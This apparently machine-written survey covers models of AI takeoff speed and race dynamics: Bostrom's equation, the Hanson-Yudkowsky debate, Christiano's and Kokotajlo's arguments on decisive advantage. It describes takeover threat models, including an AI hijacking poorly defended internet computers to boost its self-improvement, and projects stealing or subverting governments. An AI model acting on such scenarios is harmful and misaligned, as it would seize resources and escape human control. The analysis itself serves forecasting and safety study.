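# AI takeoff speed modelled as a race between developers

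## Takeoff, leads and feedback: what the models measure

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is measured by how long this takes. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. This loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

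In a single-project account of AI takeoff, one developer's AI improves itself until it surpasses all its rivals combined, and the speed depends on what happens inside that project. In a race model, several developers of similar strength compete, and the pace of work, the care taken or the outcome depends on what their competitors do. The two are hard to compare because people use "fast takeoff" to mean at least three different things.

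### Speed, smoothness and the number of projects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff by the clock. The clock starts when a machine roughly matches a human being in general reasoning, and it stops when the machine far exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give Bostrom's three ranges as follows:

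- slow: decades to centuries
- moderate: months to years
- fast: minutes to days

The ranges correspond to what people could still do in response to a takeoff. Governments can negotiate treaties and try out new institutions if it takes decades, but can rely only on what they prepared beforehand if it takes hours.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first completes one within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which is slow only compared with the growth that follows. Sarma and colleagues note that the two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently, since AI might improve very quickly inside a laboratory before anyone outside uses it. Clock time is the better measure for a contest between laboratories,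 because the contest could be over before output statistics change.

A takeoff can be continuous, meaning free of sudden jumps, without being slow. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, uses the researcher Katja Grace's measure of a jump, which is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate of progress. If a score had been rising by 10 points a year and one new system adds 50, that is a five-year jump. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests, as a weak expectation, that smooth takeoffs take less calendar time on average. When AI improves smoothly, developers use each generation to help build the next, whereas a late jump suggests that nobody had seriously applied AI to AI research until near the end.

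*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of an attempt to map the disputes about AI risk as linked hypotheses, treats locality, or whether one project takes off or many do, as its own question and sorts some well-known positions by it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion (feedback strong enough to make progress nearly vertical over a wide range), with the resulting power held by a few systems or only one. Christiano also expects an explosion, but spread over many comparable systems. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, expects no explosion and no single winner, though he does expect an economy that doubles in weeks to months. So we can't tell from speed alone how many projects will be competing, because the whole field could accelerate together even in an explosion.

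### Leads and gaps

A developer here is a company, state programme or team that builds frontier AI and decides its own pace. The frontier is the most capable AI that any developer has on a given date.

A leader's advantage can be measured as a time lead, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, or as a capability gap, which is how much more capable the leader is at one moment. Suppose capability doubles every six months in both projects, and the leader stands at 8 units while the follower stands at 4. The time lead is six months and the gap is 4 units. A year later they stand at 32 and 16, so the time lead is still six months but the gap has quadrupled to 16 units. Whether the lead is stable or growing rapidly therefore depends on which measure is used.

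The size of the gap also depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) illustrates this with chess programs. Their progress looks roughly linear in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and progress on that measure is exponential. A time lead doesn't depend on the scale, because the follower matches the leader's present system on the same date whatever numbers one assigns to the two. However, nobody can observe a time lead directly in the present. One has to guess how fast the follower will move, or wait until it has caught up.

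Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. No particular number of months defines it, because a six-month lead might matter very little while AI improves slowly but a great deal if the leader's system can develop whole new technologies in that time.

### Bostrom's equation and its three cases

Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

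rate of improvement = work applied ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the design effort going into it, weighted by quality (Bostrom calls this "optimization power"), and R is recalcitrance, the amount of work needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If a team supplies 10 units of work a month and each unit of intelligence takes 5, the system gains 2 units of intelligence a month. Doubling the team or halving the recalcitrance would raise the gain to 4.

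The work comes from three places: the AI itself, the people on its project, and the rest of the world, whose ideas and chips the project can use. Early on, the AI contributes little. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, it contributes more than the other two together. Well past that point, the human contribution is small enough to ignore. If we also assume, for simplicity, that the AI spends all its ability on improving itself, then O equals I and the equation becomes dI/dt = I / R. How fast the system improves then depends on how recalcitrance changes along the way.

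With time measured in months, each case starts at I = 1 with a recalcitrance of 12, so ability initially rises at one-twelfth of a unit a month.

If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt = I / 12. The rate of growth is proportional to ability, so ability grows exponentially, as I = e^(t/12), and doubles every 8.3 months.

If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that doubling ability halves the effort each step takes, then R = 12 / I and dI/dt = I² / 12. Integrating gives I = 12 / (12 − t). Ability reaches 2 at month 6, 4 at month 9 and 8 at month 10.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite ability at month 12.

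If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, then R = 12 × I, and the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability. The equation becomes dI/dt = 1/12, so I grows linearly, as I = 1 + t/12, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

| Recalcitrance | Growth | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 8 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exponential | 8.3 months | 25 months | 6.9 years |
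| Falls as 1/I | Infinite at month 12 | 6 months | 10.5 months | just under 12 months |
| Rises with I | Linear | 12 months | 7 years | 999 years |

After three months the three systems stand at 1.28, 1.33 and 1.25, too close to tell apart with any realistic noise in the measurements. Ord warns more generally that returns over a finite stretch do not determine whether a process will explode.

The three cases are points on a continuum. Ord writes the standard model as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability. An exponent of 0 gives linear growth, 1 gives exponential growth, and anything above 1 makes capability infinite at a finite date. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance varies as I^(1−r), so recalcitrance falling as 1/I corresponds to an exponent of 2. But the exponent fixes only the shape of the curve, so exponential growth isn't necessarily slow. With an exponent of 1.1 and the same starting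 pace as above, capability becomes infinite after ten years, whereas exponential growth that doubles capability every month multiplies it a thousandfold within ten months.

Bostrom illustrates falling recalcitrance with a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months under constant outside effort, which would be roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software combined. Constant effort and exponential improvement together imply that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Once the AI's own work is included, the next doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months. The assumption of constant effort is the weak point because, as Ord observes, Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, needed ever more labour and capital to keep it going. If effort doubles as often as capacity does, the same equation gives constant recalcitrance,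 and capacity no longer becomes infinite at a finite date. Later modellers have tried to estimate the strength of the feedback from data.

The equation also fits the opposite view, in which what Bostrom calls recalcitrance rises. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, on which a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from superintelligent AI. The delay could come from diminishing returns to algorithmic progress or from limits on hardware, data or theoretical insight.

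### Why growth rarely gets to infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The formulas are meant to describe part of the curve before some limit takes over. But Ord objects that a smooth equation leaves out how long each round of the feedback loop takes. A new system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

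Modelling progress in steps rather than as a smooth curve makes a large difference. Suppose recalcitrance falls as before, but a new system arrives only every three months, adding three months' progress at its predecessor's rate. Ability goes from 1 to 1.25, 1.64, 2.31 and then 3.7 at month 12, when the smooth curve has already gone to infinity. After another year it is about 3,200. This growth is still faster than any exponential, but ability is finite at every date.

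Growth becomes truly infinite only if the rounds themselves shrink quickly towards zero. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years, so infinitely many of them fit into that time. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real rounds could keep shrinking like this indefinitely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, but those probably run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months to produce results, and new chipmaking technology can take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once they can get no shorter, and later flatten out.

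An infinite score can also result merely from the choice of scale. If ability is measured by the average time between mistakes, a system that stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks scores infinity, even if it does nothing else well.

### Speed decides races, and races change speed

The simplest way to link takeoff speed to the outcome of a race is to compare how long takeoff lasts with the leader's time lead. If takeoff lasts three weeks and the lead is three months, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If takeoff lasts twenty years, the same lead hardly matter​s, and several projects go through takeoff side by side. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether capability growth accelerates while both projects are in takeoff. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all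 result more likely. That conclusion depends on the leader keeping its improvements to itself. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists easy trade in code and "cognitive content" between AIs among the factors that would spread the advantage to other projects.

The question so far has been who wins at a given takeoff speed, but competition can also affect the speed. Having several projects is not enough for this, since they might not be competing. A reply posted under Barnett's catalogue distinguishes a collective takeoff, in which several systems speed up without competing in the short term, from a multipolar takeoff, in which rivalry gives each system a reason to improve quickly.

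In Bostrom's equation, rivalry affects progress mostly through the human share of the effort. It can draw money and researchers into a project, but it can also make rivals stop publishing. Suppose the AI supplies 20 units of work, its own team 30, and ideas from the rest of the field 50. If secrecy cuts that 50 to 20, progress slows by 30%. Later, when the AI alone supplies 900 units, the same loss slows progress by only about 3%. Under this equation, competitors therefore affect speed most before the crossover, unless improvements made by their AI systems also spread between projects.

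Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models several developers at once. For each developer, Burtsev compares how much a small improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next step. When the ratio of the first to the second exceeds one, improvements amplify themselves. In the basic model, extra money and staff raise the pace without changing this ratio, but sharing work between developers raises the ratio itself. For example, if two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work and each gains a further 0.4 from the other's, their combined ratio is 1.1, and together they can sustain feedback that neither could sustain alone.

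Burtsev then runs three scenarios. The interval from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts 6.1 years among closed laboratories and 2.8 years in an open field, even though research effort is 20% lower in the open field. With global competition and effort 20% above the closed laboratories' level, human-level AI arrives soonest, after 9.0 years, but superintelligence takes about 4.4 years more. The settings are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. Effort, sharing and the length of the loop all differ between the scenarios, so the differences in timing can't be attributed to any one of them. Burtsev also fixes the developers' effort in advance, so laboratories in the model can't respond to a rival's gains by working faster or skipping a safety test.

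## The argument that one project would outrun all the others

In Burtsev's scenarios, laboratories that share their work get from human-level AI to superintelligence sooner than laboratories that don't. People who expect a single winner can accept that sharing helps early on, but they think one project's AI will eventually gain more by working on itself than from anything its rivals publish or sell. The best-known argument for this comes from a debate in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

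Yudkowsky predicted that AI capability would rise fast, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and locally, inside one system rather than across the economy. He called this "foom". In Hanson's summary, a single AI could go within a few weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world, mostly by its own internal work. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, allowed for slower takeoffs and larger projects but still thought a single winner likely unless the projects collaborated extensively beforehand.

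The argument needs five premises:

1. AI can do the research that improves AI.
2. The returns to this research don't diminish so fast that progress stalls.
3. For the leading project, having its AI work on itself is the quickest way to improve, quicker than trading with others.
4. The project's improvements stay private.
5. The process finishes before any rival catches up.

If the returns are large enough, the conclusion that one project would outrun the others needs little further argument. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, imagines a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival is likely to find the same trick in that time, and the finder has no reason to sell it. He calls this too extreme to be plausible, but it explains why he and Hanson spent so much of the debate on returns. With more modest returns, the outcome depends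 heavily on trade, secrecy and timing.

### Improvement that feeds on itself

Suppose a programmer asks a capable AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, but if the AI's own memory uses the old method, the AI can install the new one and then do every later task, including the next improvement, with a better memory. Yudkowsky thought this differed in kind from anything in human history. Science and computers gave people better methods and tools but did not change their brains.

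Yudkowsky compared the difference between research that leaves the researcher unchanged and research that improves the researcher to the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. Technology has already grown roughly exponentially with unchanged human brains doing the research, so he expected steeper growth once the research also improved the researcher.

Self-improvement could also stall. A programmer can run an optimising compiler, which makes programs run faster, on the compiler's own code. The compiler might become 50% faster, but only once. Eurisko, an early program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to die out like this or to run away, with only a narrow range of conditions giving growth at a pace people could follow. He compared this to a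 nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 new neutrons on average, about 0.25% of the original number remain after 10,000 rounds, whereas an average of 1.0006 multiplies the number four hundredfold.

But the width of the middle range depends on the model. In the standard model that Ord describes, any exponent between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stalls nor explodes, which is a wide range. Yudkowsky himself doubted that anyone could solve such equations to get a realistic description of a self-improving AI.

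Yudkowsky's main evidence about returns came from evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and natural selection produced it without any visible slowdown near the end. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He inferred that better minds don't become drastically harder to design up to the human level. But he later conceded that selection for intelligence had probably strengthened over this period, so we can't conclude much about whether the design problem was getting easier. The evidence also stops at the human level, where takeoff starts.

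Hanson looked for a past case of a small team improving its own tools and chose Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer. Engelbart proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones mostly accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many little things, with occasional bigger ones.

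Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken off, even with his own chip factory and power station, because the feedback from using computers to improve computers was too weak. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) tests the strength of such feedback by asking how much later or sooner the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years ago, or were given computers from ten years ahead. Yudkowsky didn't know the answer, but one can ask the same about AI developers and their models.

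Hanson also distrusted the mathematics. In a real economy, dozens of things speed one another up, usually producing exponential growth, with rare shifts to a faster rate. A model that includes only two of these things and omits diminishing returns can easily go to infinity. A real takeoff needs a feedback loop strong enough to overcome everything that dampens it. Hanson estimated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so making the next one possible, would multiply its effectiveness about a million times. He considered this nowhere near enough for a takeoff, and saw no sign in past AI research of such a dense series of breakthroughs.

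### A slightly worse version comes first

Even if self-improvement does run away, other AIs might be nearly as capable as the first one to achieve it. Christiano argued in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving itself, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it. Rivals will have one too, so when the leader's AI becomes very good at AI research, the leader will be competing with laboratories that slightly weaker AI has already sped up, rather than with people working unaided.

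Yudkowsky's answer is that two AIs can be nearly the same and still fall on opposite sides of a threshold, just as 0.9994 and 1.0006 are on either side of 1. He saw a hint of such a threshold in humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same anatomy but whose achievements are very different. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lines split long enough ago for many smaller changes to have added up. A threshold alone doesn't ensure a single winner, since a project a few months behind may cross it a few months later.

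Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this again in a long written exchange in 2021. Christiano argued that when a technology is valuable, people will already have invested in worse versions of it, so developers rarely leap far past the field. Yudkowsky doubted that investors and researchers reliably see valuable technologies coming. They struggled to find events on which their forecasts differed, but they did disagree about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

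In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad within days of each other. This supports Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would progress, but only slightly, because a single event is weak evidence for his 16% forecast over Christiano's 8%. The result fits Christiano's view of the number of projects better, since two rivals reached the same level almost together.

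### Working alone or trading

Engelbart's team could write better software, but it had to buy its chips and electricity. It couldn't improve either, and other people could buy them too. Yudkowsky concluded that the more of its own inputs a project makes, the more strongly its improvements compound.

Yudkowsky's example was a race to run copies of human minds on computers, in a world that already has factories able to build almost anything from atoms. If the copies think ten thousand times faster than people, fifty minutes give them nearly a year of work. Suppose one state finds a way to make its copies 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else does. Its copies could find another such improvement or two before the others have the first. A fifty-minute lead could then decide the race, though it would mean nothing in today's computer industry, where using a new idea may require a new factory.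 Yudkowsky thought the scenario unrealistic and used it to show how races become less stable as projects rely less on outside suppliers.

Hanson replied that technology doesn't generally make production more local. Large plants are often cheaper to run. In bulk processing, for example, a plant's output rises with its volume but the cost of its machinery rises roughly with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. A project that made everything itself would give up such savings. Hanson later compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith inventing all of industry in his own forge.

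Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* puts this choice into equations. Hoffman points out that the argument requires self-improvement to be the fastest way to make progress, not just a fast one. If an AI could improve more quickly by trading with the rest of the economy, its progress would be tied to everyone else's.

In the model, an AI's intelligence I depends on its software S and its hardware H:

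I = S^α × H^β

The exponents α and β determine how much each input contributes. If α is 0.5, for instance, quadrupling the software doubles intelligence. Economists use the same formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, for what an economy produces from labour and capital. The AI writes its own software but has to earn money to buy hardware. If it spends a share A of its effort on software and the rest on earning money, then

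dS/dt = b × I × A

dH/dt = c × I × (1 − A)

where b and c are the amounts of software and hardware that one unit of effort yields.

The split that raises intelligence fastest is A = α / (α + β). With exponents of 0.6 for software and 0.4 for hardware, the AI should spend 60% of its effort on its own code and 40% on earning money. The price of hardware doesn't change this split. If chips become cheaper, the AI gets more of them for the same 40% of its effort. The split also doesn't change if the AI's work earns more as the economy grows.

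The sum of the exponents, α + β, determines the kind of growth. Suppose software and hardware both double. If the sum is 1, intelligence doubles too, so the AI adds to its inputs twice as fast as before. Their percentage growth rate stays the same, which means growth is exponential. If the sum is below 1, intelligence less than doubles, the growth rate falls, and the AI grows only polynomially (like a fixed power of time). If the sum is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

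If the two exponents are equal and software and hardware both start out growing at 10% a month, a thousandfold gain in intelligence takes about 19 years when the exponents sum to 0.8, just under 6 years when they sum to 1, and just under 3 years when they sum to 1.2. Hoffman also tries a version in which intelligence is the logarithm of software times hardware. In that version an even split is best, but the three growth conditions no longer apply, and intelligence rises very slowly.

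We can also use the equations to estimate how much isolation would slow an AI's progress. If the software and hardware exponents are both 0.5 and two AIs start out improving at the same pace, the one that trades is about 400 times as intelligent after five years as it was at the start. The one that puts all its effort into software and never buys hardware is only 7 times as intelligent. Its growth would become runaway without trade only if the software exponent alone were above 1.

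A project that needs more chips has to sell something or find someone to pay for them. This ties it to customers and suppliers, and its rivals can usually buy any improved chips too. But trade doesn't rule out a single winner, because the project can sell its AI's services without revealing how the AI works. If software is the most important factor, most of the project's effort still goes into improvements that nobody else gets. Hoffman thinks a leader could end up well ahead if projects keep their algorithms secret. If projects share or license their algorithms, anyone can build a leading AI whenever doing so is profitable.

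Outside money makes it easier to stay secretive. A project that can borrow enough for hardware can leave its AI to work on software full time. Yudkowsky imagined a cruder way to avoid trading, in which an AI that is improving too slowly to matter takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Ten thousand times as much computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but even that could be enough to cross the threshold.

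### Keeping the improvements private

Yudkowsky had two reasons to expect that improvements would stay inside the project that made them. First, a leading project might not publish its work, just as hedge funds don't publish their trading methods. Second, AI systems in 2008 had such different designs that their developers could hardly have exchanged what the systems had learned. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple, whatever they go on to learn about apples is in effect written in two different languages. Yudkowsky thought a developer would find it easier to give its AI the raw data and let it learn everything from scratch, and that improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to transfer.

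Hanson expected the designs to converge, because new technologies usually start out in many competing forms and people settle on a few once they learn what works. He also said the best competitor's lead over the rest shrinks when information leaks, when competitors use common standards, and when they need inputs from one another. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs mainly because information had become leakier, and he expected this to continue.

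*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses two comparisons to show how much a leader's advantage depends on whether its improvements spread to others. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge from other countries. Early humans kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because practically no genes passed between the two. If improvements in AI spread as technology does between countries, followers can grow faster than the leader, but the leader's advantage compounds if improvements stay within one project, as genes stay within a species.

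By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he no longer considered a takeoff spread over many projects completely unthinkable. He still expected one winner, mostly because he expected the returns to be very large.

### Finishing before the others catch up

Bostrom's case depends more on timing. He looked at past technology races, including those for nuclear bombs and space flight. Katja Grace (2014) reports in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online group reading his book, that he found the leaders had typically been a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The first American reached space less than a month after the first Soviet cosmonaut.

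With leads like these, a takeoff lasting days would almost certainly produce a single winner. Bostrom and Ord both thought the leader could also win a longer takeoff if progress accelerated during it.

Bombs may not be a good guide to software. A country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium. Bostrom thought that even a rival closely watching the leader would need months to change its approach, but one member of the reading group asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost.

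Christiano contributed a dissenting view to the same summary, arguing that new technologies usually spread and that a small group with an advantage still does less research than the rest of the world, unless the advantage is enormous. The group also has good reason to sell its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

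A gain of that size would make the team's work worth about $10 trillion a year, compared with world output of about $80 trillion at the time. As Christiano noted, this is a modest fraction of the total, and a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* discusses the same objection, that a winner would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. But the result depends heavily on the team's initial size. A developer that spends $100 billion a year needs only a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion, and the largest developers now spend far more than $1 billion.

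A reader posting as diegocaleiro replied that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world to control it. Overpowering the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. The project could also steal, and if it stole faster than the world economy grew, it would eventually own most of the world's wealth. Another reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spanish soldiers, though epidemics and local allies helped both.

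Christiano answered that stealing works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of personnel and equipment. He thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with robbing everyone else. An AI might do well against a completely unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked close.

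Christiano was more concerned about a sudden change in what is valuable. If the capacity to do AI research went from a tiny part of the world's wealth to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this would matter only if it happened quickly and unexpectedly.

Grace adds that a very capable AI need not give its maker much power. If the maker sells copies to many customers, the copies together could do more than all of humanity while working for thousands of different people.

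### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky also made predictions about how AI would develop in the meantime. By 2023 there was enough evidence to score several of these predictions, although people who have revisited the debate disagree about some of the results.

Hanson's view that AI projects could share improvements has held up better. Nearly all the leading systems now use neural networks, and most use one design, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can help with speech and images as well as text. Developers routinely build on models that others have trained, and they can adapt a language model to handle images without enormous difficulty.

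Yudkowsky's point about incompatible minds is partly right. Developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but this generally works only if the models share much of their early training. Otherwise, the usual way to pass on knowledge is to train one model on text that the other has written. In a race between companies, however, it matters more whether research ideas can spread from one company to another, and they clearly can. A company that wants to keep an improvement to itself therefore has to rely mainly on secrecy.

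Yudkowsky was probably most wrong about computing power. In 2008 he suspected that an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability. Hanson expected AI to advance mostly when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. Modern deep learning began much this way in 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet used graphics chips to train a far larger network than would otherwise have been practical. Between 2012 and 2020 the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

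This counts against the "brain in a basement" scenario. A project that needs a vast number of chips has to raise money, deal with suppliers and house the machines, which makes it easier to notice. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that algorithms have also improved quickly, and that a trained model needs far less hardware to run than it took to train. There may also be an undiscovered method that needs much less hardware. But developers have used huge amounts of hardware to get this far, so the hardware term in Hoffman's model is far from negligible.

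It is harder to say who was right about insights. Yudkowsky thought that about ten important ones might separate the AI of the time from superhuman AI, while Hanson expected a long series of small refinements. The transformer is a simple idea that proved very powerful, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited hundreds of small changes for the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A large team is better placed to make that many changes than a small one.

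They also disagreed about how much AI would need to inherit from human culture. Yudkowsky thought the right design could do without most of it. He took as evidence AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow systems to be capable of this. Language models, the most general systems, learn from a large fraction of everything people have written. Much of that text is available to every developer, so it gives none of them much of a lead.

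Yudkowsky was right about some other things, but they aren't much evidence about the number of winners. He correctly dismissed Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, in which Hanson saw promise. He also expected AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains, while Hanson thought the copies were slightly more likely to come first.

Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect many specialised AIs that could match people only collectively. He argued that an AI good enough to replace a human biologist could also learn many other jobs. General-purpose language models look more like what Yudkowsky described, but several companies have them, so general ability hasn't let one project outrun all the others so far.

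Developers have become more secretive since 2023, but their methods haven't stayed secret for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering, but it did not publish the details of the training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights and a paper describing how it was trained. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without first studying worked examples by people, much as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. But R1-Zero started from a model already trained on human text, so both men could claim some support from the result.

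AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Yudkowsky was right that AI would work on AI, but this is happening at several companies at once, with people still involved.

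## How a head start grows, shrinks or leaks away

Even if several companies go through takeoff together, one could end up far ahead of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued this in a 2019 essay published by AI Impacts. He accepted Christiano's picture, in which progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster and involves many projects. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world. He later found a serious mistake in the argument.

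### Why a short lead might be enough

Kokotajlo's first premise was that in the industrial era a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world. He compared military strength using chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He thought that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state had been at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he gave the Germany of 1939 a 400-point advantage over the entire world of about 1910. This is debatable, since an army sent back in time would have trouble finding fuel and spare parts.

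If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it takes only 0.3 to 3 years. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of that length should then give the same advantage as a 30-year lead at the original pace. He also thought such leads were common. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb four years after the United States.

The last premise was that a leader could keep its lead by hoarding ideas. In Kokotajlo's toy model, every project decides whether to publish each discovery it makes, and can use its own secrets plus all published ideas. Suppose the world has published 1,000 ideas, the leader has 50 secrets and the runner-up has 30. The leader can use 1,050 ideas and the runner-up 1,030, so the leader is ahead without having to discover more than everyone else combined.

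Kokotajlo expected research to speed up more than leaks and spying, which depend on people and institutions that would still work at their usual pace. He also thought investors or a government could support a secretive project for about five years, and noted that DeepMind was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought one company would leak much less than a whole economy.

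He imagined a leader that starts a year ahead and loses half of that lead to spying, sales and leaks. He wrote that the remaining six months would by then be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, and would reach 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

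In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew the premise that a leader could probably keep its lead. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its follower lacks. If the follower gains 10 ideas a year, it needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 100 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years. The leader is still 30 ideas ahead and nothing has leaked, but its lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths.

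Kokotajlo rebuilt the toy model with this in mind, assuming that a project's pace is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project hoards all its ideas, each grows on its own. The gap in ideas then widens, but the follower stays the same number of years behind, as with any two projects that double at the same rate. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart.

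The result is different if most ideas are public. Kokotajlo supposed that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries that everyone can use. At 100 new ideas a year, only 10 are the leader's own. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a gap of about 300 ideas, but it has 30. Closing the shortfall would take more than two decades even if the follower discovered nothing by itself. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

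This also greatly weakens the claim that short leads are enough. If research speeds up tenfold everywhere, the lead a project needs falls from 30 years to 3, but a 3-year lead shrinks to about 0.3 years, which is still a tenth of what the leader needs. A general speed-up doesn't bring anyone closer to world domination. That depends on how much of the progress the leader makes itself and keeps from its rivals.

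Kokotajlo still believed that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, and that leads of a few months to a few years are common. He also thought that 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough for a single company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company taking over the government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", not going to war with the United States.

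### The same lead on three growth curves

A fixed lead in time can matter very little or a great deal, depending on how capability grows. Suppose two developers follow the same capability curve, the second is always three months behind, and neither learns from the other.

If capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead is three-quarters of a doubling, so the leader is always 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as the follower.

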